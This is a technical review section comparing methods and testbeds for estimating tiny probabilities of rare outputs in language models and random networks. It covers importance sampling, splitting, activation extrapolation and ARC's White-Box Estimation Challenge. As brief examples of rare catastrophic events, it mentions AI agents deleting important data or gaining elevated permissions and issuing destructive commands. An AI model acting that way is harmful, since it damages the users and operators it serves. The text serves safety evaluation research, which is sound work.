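Reporting results by type of difficulty makes the mix of problems matter less. An overall ranking on the 20-problem set gives more weight to two-variable functions because there are more of them. Moustapha and colleagues also reported results separately by number of variables and by reliability index, but their group with an index of 3.5 or more has only five problems, one of them barely above the limit. Larger groups would make the results more reliable, and exact formulas could supply many of the missing problems. For example, failure outside a ball of radius 13.50 in a hundred dimensions has a probability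 of 10⁻⁶, so it would supply the missing case of a rare failure with many variables.

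## Existing testbeds for rare outputs of neural networks

Researchers have also begun to test estimators of small probabilities on neural networks, where failure might mean that a language model gives a dangerous instruction. A rare-output testbed consists of networks, input distributions and target outputs, with reference values for the small probabilities of those outputs. Early work dealt with images. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers in 2019, using a Markov chain that moved between input images by random steps. This approach is difficult to use with text, which cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts.

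A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It then either outputs the token with the highest logit or draws the next token at random, with probabilities that increase with the logits. The randomness in a testbed can come from the input or from the random choice of tokens.

### A target token that must rank first

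In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) gave random inputs to three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The transformers have one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs are sequences of independent random tokens from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, English words and Spanish tokens. The model always outputs the token with the highest logit, and a failure occurs when that token is the chosen target.

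For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) and counted how often each token ranked first. One run gives reference probabilities for the whole vocabulary. They chose 256 targets at random from the tokens with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

Each method had a budget of 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that many samples, plain Monte Carlo finds a target with p = 10⁻⁹ in about one run in 15,000. At p = 10⁻⁵, the easiest case, it finds one in about half of all runs.

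Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and finalised them before running them on the other four, which guards against tuning the methods to the test distributions. The results were qualitatively the same on both sets.

### How noisy the references are

The expected number of hits in a reference run is 2³²p. At p = 10⁻⁹ this is only 4.3, so the reference estimate has a relative error of 48%. The error falls to 15% at 10⁻⁸, 5% at 10⁻⁷ and 0.5% at 10⁻⁵. A 1% error at 10⁻⁹ would take 10¹³ inputs, more than 2,000 times as many as the reference run uses.

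The noise affects a large part of the testbed. Parulekar and Liu report that 22% of the targets have fewer than 20 hits and 34% have fewer than 50.

The selection rule also biases the reference values of the rarest tokens upwards. A token qualifies only if its measured frequency is at least 10⁻⁹, which requires at least five hits. A token with a true probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ qualifies in 43% of reference runs, and in those runs its reference value averages 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. If such a token is included, a perfect estimate of its probability always looks too low.

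### Searching for inputs and extrapolating

Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of methods. The first is importance sampling over inputs, which more often samples tokens that raise the target's logit. A simple version changes the distribution at each position separately. It can fail if the target ranks first only for certain combinations of tokens, such as when the last two tokens are the same. A second version uses a Markov chain to sample whole inputs, so it can account for such combinations. Both versions need to find inputs that produce the target.

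The second kind extrapolates from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The main method, called recombination here, collects the activation vectors just before the logits for n ordinary inputs. It splits each vector into a component along a chosen direction and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder. The estimate is the fraction of these n² artificial vectors that give the target the highest logit. With n = 2¹⁶, there are 2³² artificial vectors, as many as the inputs in a reference run. The method assumes that the component and the remainder are independent, but its construction only ensures that they are uncorrelated. A simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

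Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a reference probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and many methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing the constants a, b and c to minimise the loss. After this adjustment, importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than the best constant guess, which represented plain Monte Carlo.

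Parulekar and Liu object that this adjustment requires the true answers, which users of the methods do not have. It can also hide a bias. If a method's estimates were always 100 times too high, setting a to 0.01 would give it a perfect score.

### Splitting among activations

Parulekar and Liu kept the models, distributions and reference values and added a method that applies splitting to activation vectors instead of text. These vectors have 512 coordinates and can be changed in small steps. Each vector's score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target ranks first when the score is positive. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring 40% of 2,000 vectors at each level, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels.

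The Markov chains need a probability distribution for the vectors. Parulekar and Liu use the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and treat the coordinates as independent after a linear transformation. The method therefore estimates the target's probability under this fitted distribution, which may differ from its probability under real inputs. Some of the vectors the chains reach may not correspond to any text.

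The choice of tail can greatly affect the estimates. In a test with 12 targets and hexadecimal inputs, the number of estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low was one with five degrees of freedom, six with ten, and 11 with a normal distribution. The choice made much less difference on two other input distributions.

Repeated runs do little to reveal such errors because, as in Breitung's two-region problem, the estimates can be close to each other and still far from the true value. For a given target, the typical standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.3. The errors varied between targets with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 on the same scale, or factors of 5 to more than 1,000.

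The new method also takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as recombination and three to seven times as long as importance sampling, so the methods were not compared using equal amounts of computation.

### A ranking that depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu score the methods without adjusting the estimates. Their loss has a parameter α that controls how heavily it penalises underestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate m times too high and one m times too low have nearly the same loss, about 2√m + 2/√m − 4. At α = 2, the loss is almost identical to the Itakura–Saito loss, except that a small constant keeps it finite when the estimate is zero. The table gives the average losses over the eight input distributions.

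| α | Layers | Splitting | Recombination | Importance sampling by position | Importance sampling of whole inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 17 | 67 | 225 | 456 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 51 | 54 | 443 | 453 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 28 | 47 | 707 | 380 |
| 2 | 1 | 670 | 8 | 84,000 | 312,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 20,500 | 2,000 | 338,000 | 285,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 4,500 | 860 | 538,000 | 279,000 |

At α = 1.5, splitting has a lower loss than recombination in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution. At α = 2, it has a lower loss in none of them. Recombination tends to overestimate, which adds little to the loss when the loss mainly penalises underestimates. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but some of its estimates are far too low.

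The averages at α = 2 depend heavily on a few targets. In Parulekar and Liu's formula, the penalty for a zero estimate is about 3,000 if the reference is 10⁻⁹ but about 30 million if it is 10⁻⁵. One zero at 10⁻⁵ among a distribution's 256 targets raises its average by about 118,000. The large numbers in the lower half of the table therefore show how often a method fails completely on the less rare targets, and show little about its typical accuracy.

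Importance sampling ranks last throughout the table, although Wu and Hilton had found it better than extrapolation. This is probably mainly because its many zero estimates are now scored without adjustment. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the public code for recombination, which improved that method's results.

Noise in the reference values does not explain splitting's advantage at α = 1.5. For targets with 50 to 200 hits, where the reference error is at most 14%, splitting's loss is less than half of recombination's in all three models. But recombination does better on targets with more than 2,000 hits in the two larger models. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the targets with the fewest hits, splitting no longer led in every model. They therefore claim an advantage for splitting only on the rarer targets.

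### Random outputs from a fixed prompt

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead fix the prompt and sample the model's output at random. They use GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Their 319 events come from three families. In the largest, failure means that a chosen token appears at least once among the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. In the second, it means that three chosen tokens all appear, in a given order or in any order. In the third, it means that a simple classifier gives the text a profanity score above a threshold.

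A token can appear at any position and after many different beginnings, so one text that contains it gives little information about its total probability. For the first family, however, accurate reference values take little computation, because the model computes the probability of every possible next token at each step, including those it does not draw.

### Adding up first occurrences

Let v be the chosen token and L the length of the output. If v appears at all, it appears for the first time at exactly one position, so its probability is the sum over positions of the probability of a first occurrence there. Suppose the first ℓ − 1 tokens do not include v. The probability that v comes next is then p(v | y₁ … yℓ₋₁), which the model supplies exactly. Averaging over the possible beginnings gives

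P(v appears) = E[ Σ p(v | y₁ … yℓ₋₁) × 1(v has not yet appeared) ], with ℓ running from 1 to L

where the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To use the formula, a program generates ordinary outputs, adds up the probabilities of v at each step until v appears or the output ends, and averages these sums. An output of three tokens in which v had probabilities of 2 × 10⁻⁹, 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 1 × 10⁻⁹ contributes 8 × 10⁻⁹, although v never appeared. The same outputs provide reference values for every token in the vocabulary.

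This is closely related to conditional Monte Carlo, because it replaces a random draw with its exact probability. However, each term is conditional on a different beginning, so the variance is not always lower than for plain Monte Carlo. For example, if v has probability ½ at every step, it is almost certain to appear within 50 tokens, so plain Monte Carlo would nearly always return 1. The sum would equal half the number of tokens drawn until v appears, which varies considerably. For rare tokens, the sums are usually far more precise.

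Yang and colleagues used 1,024,000 outputs for each combination of model and length in the first family and 512,000 in the other two. The table gives the reference errors for the rarest reported event in several settings.

| Event | Model | Output length | Reference probability | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ThumbnailImage" appears | GPT-2 Small | 50 | 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.74% |
| "meio" appears | Gemma-2 | 10 | 1.08 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.32% |
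| "the", "was", "connect" in this order | GPT-2 Small | 10 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.2% |
| The same tokens in any order | GPT-2 Small | 10 | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.2% |
| Profanity score above 0.999 | GPT-2 Small | 10 | 8.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 15% |
| Profanity score above 0.999 | Gemma-2 | 10 | 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 18% |

Plain Monte Carlo would need about 4.6 × 10¹² outputs to match the first row, 4.5 million times as many. The advantage shrinks when three tokens must appear, because the formula can replace only the draw that completes the event, and the first two tokens must still appear by chance. The profanity references are plain counts, so they have the largest errors even though these events are by far the most common in the table.

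The small errors in the first two rows are estimated from the simulated outputs and could be too low. Suppose one output in ten million begins a passage of computer code in which "ThumbnailImage" has a 1% chance of appearing. Such passages would contribute 10⁻⁹ to the probability, a quarter of the reference value, but about 90% of reference runs would contain none of them.

The importance sampling results provide a rough check on the reference probabilities, because they come from a different sampling distribution. For four tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, estimates from 128 samples were within about 36% of the references, so a 25% error in a reference could go unnoticed.

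### The gain over plain Monte Carlo

Yang and colleagues' own method trains a modified copy of the model to produce the target token more often, with a penalty for departing from the original. It then samples outputs from the copy and computes a likelihood ratio for each by multiplying one factor per token. Training takes 38,400 outputs per event.

They measure the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference. This standard is loose, because plain Monte Carlo meets it with about three expected hits. Yang and colleagues measure error on a logarithmic scale, which avoids the problem that relative error penalizes underestimates too lightly. Under squared relative error, their largest apparent improvement over plain Monte Carlo was on a token with probability near 10⁻¹⁰, for which the estimates were worst.

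For ten GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ and outputs of 50 tokens, the geometric mean number of samples needed was about 1,103 for the trained copy and 9.24 × 10⁷ for plain Monte Carlo. Training takes about 18 minutes per event, and drawing 1,103 samples takes 28 seconds. With training time included, the average gain over plain Monte Carlo is a factor of about 949.

The two average budgets imply a gain of about 1,900. The lower figure averages the gains on individual events, so some of the ten events must have needed far more samples than the others. A single event on which the method did no better than plain Monte Carlo would explain the difference.

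The gains are smaller for combinations of tokens. With training included, they reach 35 for the rarest ordered sequence and 11 for the rarest unordered set. For the most common sequences and sets, training takes much more computation than it saves.

Yang and colleagues also tested several rival methods on the single-token events, including a Markov chain method by Dorman and colleagues that repeatedly regenerates the end of an output. The Markov chain method gave good estimates for a token with probability 6 × 10⁻⁴ but never produced any of the three tested tokens with probabilities below 10⁻⁵, even with 1.38 times the computing budget. As in other comparisons by a method's developers, the rival methods may not have had the best possible settings. For example, the Markov chain method was not tuned for individual events.

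The single-token events also give the new method an unusually good training signal: the logarithm of the target's probability at each step, averaged over the output. Anyone with access to these probabilities could use the sum of first occurrences instead of the new method. For "ThumbnailImage", 1,103 ordinary outputs would give a relative error of about 23% with no training. The method is therefore unnecessary on the events that test it most precisely. Yang and colleagues use these events as stand-ins for ones without this shortcut, such as an agent deleting important data. How well the method would work on those events depends on whether someone can find an equally good training signal.

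### Estimates from the weights alone

The most unusual of these methods does not use sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a weight matrix and applying a fixed function to each number. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the weights are drawn at random, then held fixed while the inputs vary. In the rare-event test, failure means that a number in the last layer exceeds 3.

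With only one layer of weights, the failure set would be a half-space and the failure probability would be exactly Φ(−3/r), where r is the length of the weight vector. Each further layer bends the boundary of the failure set, and the probability no longer has a simple formula. Wu and colleagues instead track the distribution of the activations through the network.

1. Start with the inputs' mean of zero and their covariance matrix, which is the identity.
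2. At each weight matrix W, replace the mean μ with Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ with WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. At each fixed function, treat the activations as normal and compute their new mean and covariances. In these networks the function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the results are not really normal and this step is an approximation.
4. Repeat until the last layer, where the fixed function is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Its mean is the estimated failure probability.

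The version used for rare events also tracks third-order cumulants, which describe how the activations depart from a normal distribution.

The reference probabilities come from plain Monte Carlo with 2³⁴ samples, about 17 billion. The networks in the rare-event test have four hidden layers of 256 units each. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method had a relative error of less than 30% at probabilities around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Plain Monte Carlo with 5,695 samples would have an error of about 1,000% there, and the reference error is 0.6%. The method outperformed all the alternatives tested down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, where the reference error is about 6%.

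These results apply to networks with random weights. Training gives the weights a structure that the approximation does not account for, and Wu and colleagues write that they would need to adapt the method for partially trained networks. Depth is also a problem. In their tests on estimating average outputs, the method's most detailed version did worse than plain Monte Carlo in networks with eight hidden layers, although their theory predicts that it would do better again in wider networks.

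## What language model testbeds can and cannot borrow

Most classical benchmarks have a simple definition of failure, few inputs or states, and a constant that makes failure rarer. Trained language models usually have none of these. However, some of the differences are smaller than they look, and several classical practices also work for language models.

### Distance to the event

A limit-state function shows how close a safe design is to failing, but many harmful outputs have no such measure. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) imagine a "catastrophe detector" that labels each output 1 or 0. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that either deletes important data or does not.

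The main obstacle with text is computing the ideal measure of progress, which is the probability that the event will happen given the tokens so far. Discreteness matters less, since the tandem queue is also discrete and linear equations still give its probability of overflow from every state. For text, the calculation means summing over all possible continuations, which Yang and colleagues put at about 10⁴⁷ for just ten tokens of GPT-2. Training a second model to predict the probability would require examples of the event, which are rare.

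For a single next token, the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit measures how far the target is from ranking first, which makes splitting among activations possible. Yes-or-no events can also be given artificial levels. For example, two nodes in a network are either connected or not, but generalised splitting creates levels by using invented repair times. A similar method might work for text.

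Splitting may not improve on plain Monte Carlo even with a sensible measure of progress. Yang and colleagues tried a related method that ranks unfinished outputs by how probable the target is over the next two tokens. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, its average efficiency was 0.87 times that of plain Monte Carlo, because repeated selection left outputs with only a few distinct beginnings.

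Their main method therefore separates the event from the signal that guides the search. If the event is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive command, the signal can reward the command alone. Rewarding the command also favours some harmless outputs, but this only wastes samples. A signal that leaves out one way the event can happen is worse, because the sampler then rarely produces outputs of that kind, and the few it does produce get enormous weights.

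### Making the event rarer

A larger buffer makes an overflow steadily rarer, but no setting of a trained network does the same for a dangerous instruction. Some other events do have such a setting. Yang and colleagues' profanity classifier adds up a weight for each token, and raising its cutoff from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises the required total from 6.9 to 9.2. In Wu and colleagues' random networks, the threshold stayed at 3 and the probabilities varied because the networks differed, but a higher threshold would make the event rarer in any one of them.

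When the event is a target token ranking first, a testbed could require that token's logit to exceed all others by a margin m. A negative m would make the event common enough for plain Monte Carlo, and a positive m would make it rarer. However, the inputs that cause the event at one margin may differ from those that cause it at another, so the rarer event is not always a harder version of the same problem.

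### Many targets, few networks

Wu and Hilton's testbed has 256 targets for each combination of model and input distribution, but only three models. If a method makes the same kind of error on many targets, those targets are not independent tests. With N targets whose errors have a correlation of r, the average error is only as informative as

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent targets. For N = 256 and r = 0.1 this is about ten.

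Errors are likely to be somewhat correlated across targets. Parulekar and Liu attribute recombination's overestimates to outliers in the activations that violate its independence assumption. Recombination reuses the same activations for every target, so the same outliers can affect many estimates. Yang and colleagues' reference values for single tokens can also share errors, since they come from a common set of outputs and one unusual passage in it would shift many values.

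Random networks avoid most of this problem because new ones take almost no effort to generate. Wu and colleagues used 205 random draws in their rare-event test. For trained models, the obvious remedy is to train the same small architecture many times from different starting weights and report results by network as well as by target.

### Estimators that read the weights

The 2019 reliability challenge hid the formula for g, while an estimator for a neural network may be allowed to read every weight. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and colleagues work, wants estimators that use this access. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to detect structure as training adds it to a model, then use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure. Ideally, this would work without any samples in which the failure occurs.

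This difference is mostly one of convention. Importance sampling for the tandem queue uses the arrival and service rates, and Au and Beck's estimator uses the oscillator's response to a push. But a testbed that reveals the weights needs a measure of effort other than the number of network runs, because a method may never run the network. The White-Box Estimation Challenge, which AIcrowd and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran in 2026, counts arithmetic operations. Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random network and must estimate its average activations within a fixed budget. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allowed any method, including sampling, and warned that the counter was "definitely hackable". The second phase prohibited all computation that the counter does not record.

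Such a testbed should also include problems on which reading the weights gives no advantage over sampling. ARC conjectures that for any computation with random inputs, some estimator that analyses the computation does at least as well as sampling. A stronger conjecture, that such an estimator can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor, is false. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) presents a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found, and also presents several families of problems in which the speedup does exist.

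### Events that resemble harm

Yang and colleagues write that constructing events that are realistic, rare and verifiable is "an entire research topic of its own". Structural engineers face a similar choice between simple functions and realistic structures, but FORM makes the same kind of error on a curved boundary whether the boundary comes from a formula or a bridge. There is much less reason to think that the process that leads GPT-2 to output "ThumbnailImage" resembles the one that would lead an agent to delete a database.

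Realistic events also need a judge, and the judge's mistakes matter more as the event gets rarer. Suppose one output in a billion is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in a million. The judge then raises about a thousand false alarms for every harmful output, so even a perfect estimate of the flagged fraction mainly measures the judge's error rate. A testbed can define the event as a flag from the judge. This makes the probability well defined, but it doesn't bring it any closer to the probability of harm.

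### Which practices carry over

The table lists six practices. Its last column separates proposals that the neural network literature already contains from inferences based on the classical problems.

| Practice | Classical precedent | Use in 2026 testbeds | Origin of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with a computable answer | tandem queue, bridge network | no, references come from sampling | inference |
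| Adjustable rarity | buffer size, distance β | partly, through a classifier cutoff | Yang and colleagues for the cutoff, otherwise inference |
| One trap for each known failure | Breitung's counterexamples | one preliminary test of a missed route | inference |
| Hidden problems on a server | 2019 reliability challenge | yes, but for average outputs | AIcrowd for averages, inference for rare events |
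| References from structure that contestants may not use | organisers' formulas | yes, by convention | Yang and colleagues |
| Repeated runs with their spread | 20-problem benchmark | yes | Yang and colleagues, Parulekar and Liu |

### Networks with a computable answer

The simplest way to get an exact probability for a trained network is to limit its inputs. A vocabulary of 20 tokens and an input length of seven tokens give 20⁷ = 1.28 billion possible inputs, fewer than the 4.3 billion that Wu and Hilton sampled for each reference run. One could run a small transformer on all of them and add up the probabilities of those that produce each target. If all inputs are equally likely, the rarest possible event has a probability of 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The reference values would have no sampling error, but seven tokens from such a small vocabulary barely resemble language.

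Another option is to add a rule to an existing model. In Wu and Hilton's setting, the tokens of each input are independent with known probabilities. A small added circuit could force the target to rank first whenever the input starts with two particular tokens, each with a probability of 10⁻⁴. This gives the event a probability of at least 10⁻⁸. If the target never ranked first in 4.3 billion inputs to the unmodified model, the model itself contributes less than 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 95% confidence, so the event's total probability is known to within about 7%. However, the rule is all or nothing, so a search gets little help until both tokens are right, and a method that reads the weights might simply detect the added circuit.

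ARC's own collections offer more test problems. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that ARC trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters, so understanding the networks won't be enough to get many reference values. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) studies random problems with no trained parameters, such as estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. With 30 true-or-false variables, a computer can find the exact fraction by checking all 2³⁰ assignments, just as it can check every combination of working and failed links in the dodecahedron network.

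### A toy model with two routes

A very small language model is enough to reproduce the failure in Breitung's two-region problem. It has three tokens: an ordinary word, a marker C that starts a passage of computer code, and a target X. The first token is C with probability 10⁻⁶ and an ordinary word otherwise. Each of the next ten tokens is X with probability 0.01 if the output began with C, and with probability 10⁻⁹ if it did not. All other tokens are ordinary words. The event is that X appears at least once, so its exact probability is

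p = (1 − 10⁻⁶)[1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰] + 10⁻⁶[1 − 0.99¹⁰]

The first term, for ordinary text, is 1.00 × 10⁻⁸, and the second, for code, is 9.56 × 10⁻⁸. Their sum is 1.06 × 10⁻⁷, 91% of which comes from code.

Suppose an importance sampler raises the probability of X to 0.1 at every step until X appears, but does not change the probabilities for the first token. A second sampler also raises the probability of C to ½. The table shows the typical result of 1,000 outputs from each.

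| Sampler | Typical estimate | Reported relative error | Comparison with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises X only | 1.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.6% | 10.6 times too low |
| Raises X and C | 1.06 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2% | correct |

The first sampler is unbiased, but only about one run in 1,500 includes an output with both C and X. That output has a weight of at least 0.1, which makes that run's estimate more than 900 times too high. The wrong answer has the smaller reported error, as in the two-region problem.

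Yang and colleagues' method might well behave like the first sampler here. Its training signal rewards a higher probability of X after the beginnings the model happens to write. It doesn't directly reward choosing C, even though C makes X likely later. In a real network, the same weights affect the probabilities of both C and X, so training might make C more likely anyway, but this would need to be tested.

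The closest existing test is a preliminary one in their appendix. They trained a copy of GPT-2 to produce the token "connect", then used it to estimate the probability that "connect" or some other token appears. The error grew as they added alternative tokens. The training signal ignored these extra routes by design, whereas in the toy model the signal targets the right token but still favours the wrong route.

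The reference value should come from the formula. If an organiser instead added up first occurrences over 1,024,000 ordinary outputs, 36% of reference runs would contain no output that begins with C. In those runs, the reference would be 1.00 × 10⁻⁸, which matches the faulty sampler's result.

An organiser can change the rarity by multiplying the two smallest probabilities, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, by the same factor. With a factor of 1,000, p is 1.06 × 10⁻⁴ and both routes keep their shares of p. The organiser can then check the formula to within about 10% using a million plain samples. At this level, about half of the first sampler's runs include an output with both C and X, so repeated runs would reveal the problem, which they would almost never do at the original level.

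Sampling temperature would be a worse way to change the rarity, because it also changes the makeup of p. A temperature T raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the toy model, code accounts for 66% of p at T = 2 and 99% at T = ½.

The main weakness of this design is that anyone who reads the model's probabilities can easily see the answer. A larger version could have hundreds of hidden states and many routes, which would make the routes much harder to find by inspection. A program could still compute p exactly by updating one number per state for each token.

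### Traps for other known failures

Wu and Hilton's reference values would be enough to build a test problem with a misleading intermediate score. Suppose target token A has a probability of 10⁻⁷, target token B has a probability of 10⁻⁵, and the event is that either ranks first. Only one token can rank first, so the exact probability of the event is the sum of the two. The logit margins of A and B are a and b, and each is negative unless its token ranks first. The score given to the methods is the larger of a and cb, where c is a positive constant.

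As in the structural example, changing c leaves the event unchanged, but a large c makes B look much further away than it is. A splitting method that follows A would return about 10⁻⁷, 100 times too low. A large c misleads only methods that rely on the given score, since any method that reads the logits could compute both margins itself.

A third trap would test for a single dominant cause, as in heavy-tailed sums. Suppose a text has ten independent words. Each word scores 1 (mildly offensive) with probability 0.05, 10 (extremely offensive) with probability 10⁻⁷, and 0 otherwise. The event occurs when the total score reaches a cutoff.

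| Cutoff | Probability through mild words alone | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

At a cutoff of 5, nearly all events come from several mild words, but at 7, more than 90% come from one extreme word. A method that learns from the common events and extends the pattern to 7 would give an estimate 13 times too low. Real words are not independent, but the calculation also works for any model with a manageable number of hidden states if it tracks the state and the running total together.

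Each trap tests a failure that researchers already know about. Harmful outputs may be difficult to estimate for reasons that no classical problem contains.

### Hidden networks on a server

The White-Box Estimation Challenge shows how a neural network benchmark can use hidden problems. In its first phase, the server scored each entry on 50 public and 50 private networks. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (2026), contestant Marius Binner pointed out an entry that used the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which suggested tuning to the public set. The organisers replied that prizes would depend only on a final run on newly generated networks. They planned to include enough networks to separate closely matched entries.

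The choice of problems can favour some methods even when the networks are hidden. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then changed the networks from 32 layers of 256 units to 16 layers of 1,024 units, to make methods like ARC's own more competitive. They announced both the change and the reason, and ARC's research goals may justify the change. But a ranking from the second phase alone would be weak evidence of which approach is better in general, and results for both network shapes would be more informative.

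Contests also produce less knowledge than their size suggests. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's forum post, cites one participant who checked 1,405 graded entries and found that 864 scored better than their own and that nearly all of those were undocumented. The challenge offers a separate prize for algorithmic contributions, which gives at least some contestants a reason to explain their methods.

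A rare-event version would need a different scoring rule, such as a logarithmic one. The existing challenge uses squared error, which penalizes an estimate three times too high four times as much as an estimate of zero. Returning zero every time would therefore beat many genuine attempts to estimate the probability.

### References that contestants may not use

Yang and colleagues withhold their reference formula from the methods they test, which can use only whether the event happened. The 2019 challenge also hid its formulas.

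For single tokens, though, a server could not enforce the separation. Importance sampling requires the original model's probability for each text the new sampler produces, so the server must score texts supplied by contestants. Contestants could then submit the beginning of an ordinary output with and without the target token at the end. The ratio of the two probabilities is the chance that the target comes next, and adding up these chances gives the reference formula. The rules can prohibit this, but someone has to inspect the contestants' code to enforce them.

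The combined event with tokens A and B has the same weakness if contestants can estimate each token's probability separately. Exact answers that organisers derive from hidden details of the network's construction are easier to protect when methods cannot read the weights. If methods can read them, the organisers must either accept that some contestants will work out how the network was built or use reference values from brute-force sampling, which don't rely on hidden details.

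### Repeated runs

Yang and colleagues draw 500 batches of 128 outputs for each event and report the error bound that 95% of the estimates fall within. Comparing the estimates with the reference exposes errors shared by all the batches, which internal checks can miss. In their test of a rival Markov chain method, chains could pass a standard convergence check without ever producing the target.

But all 500 batches come from the same trained copy of the model, so their spread doesn't include variation between training runs. If training found the code route in the toy model only four times out of five, batches from one successful copy would not show the failures. Repeating the training ten times for each of the 60 GPT-2 events with ten-token outputs would take about a day and a half on the graphics processor they used, or about a week with 50-token outputs.

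The tolerance also affects which samplers pass. The first sampler in the toy model, whose estimate is 10.6 times too low, only just fails Yang and colleagues' factor-of-ten standard. If code accounted for 89% of the probability instead of 91%, the sampler would usually pass even though it misses the main route entirely. A factor-of-two tolerance would catch this error, but it requires more samples and more precise reference values.
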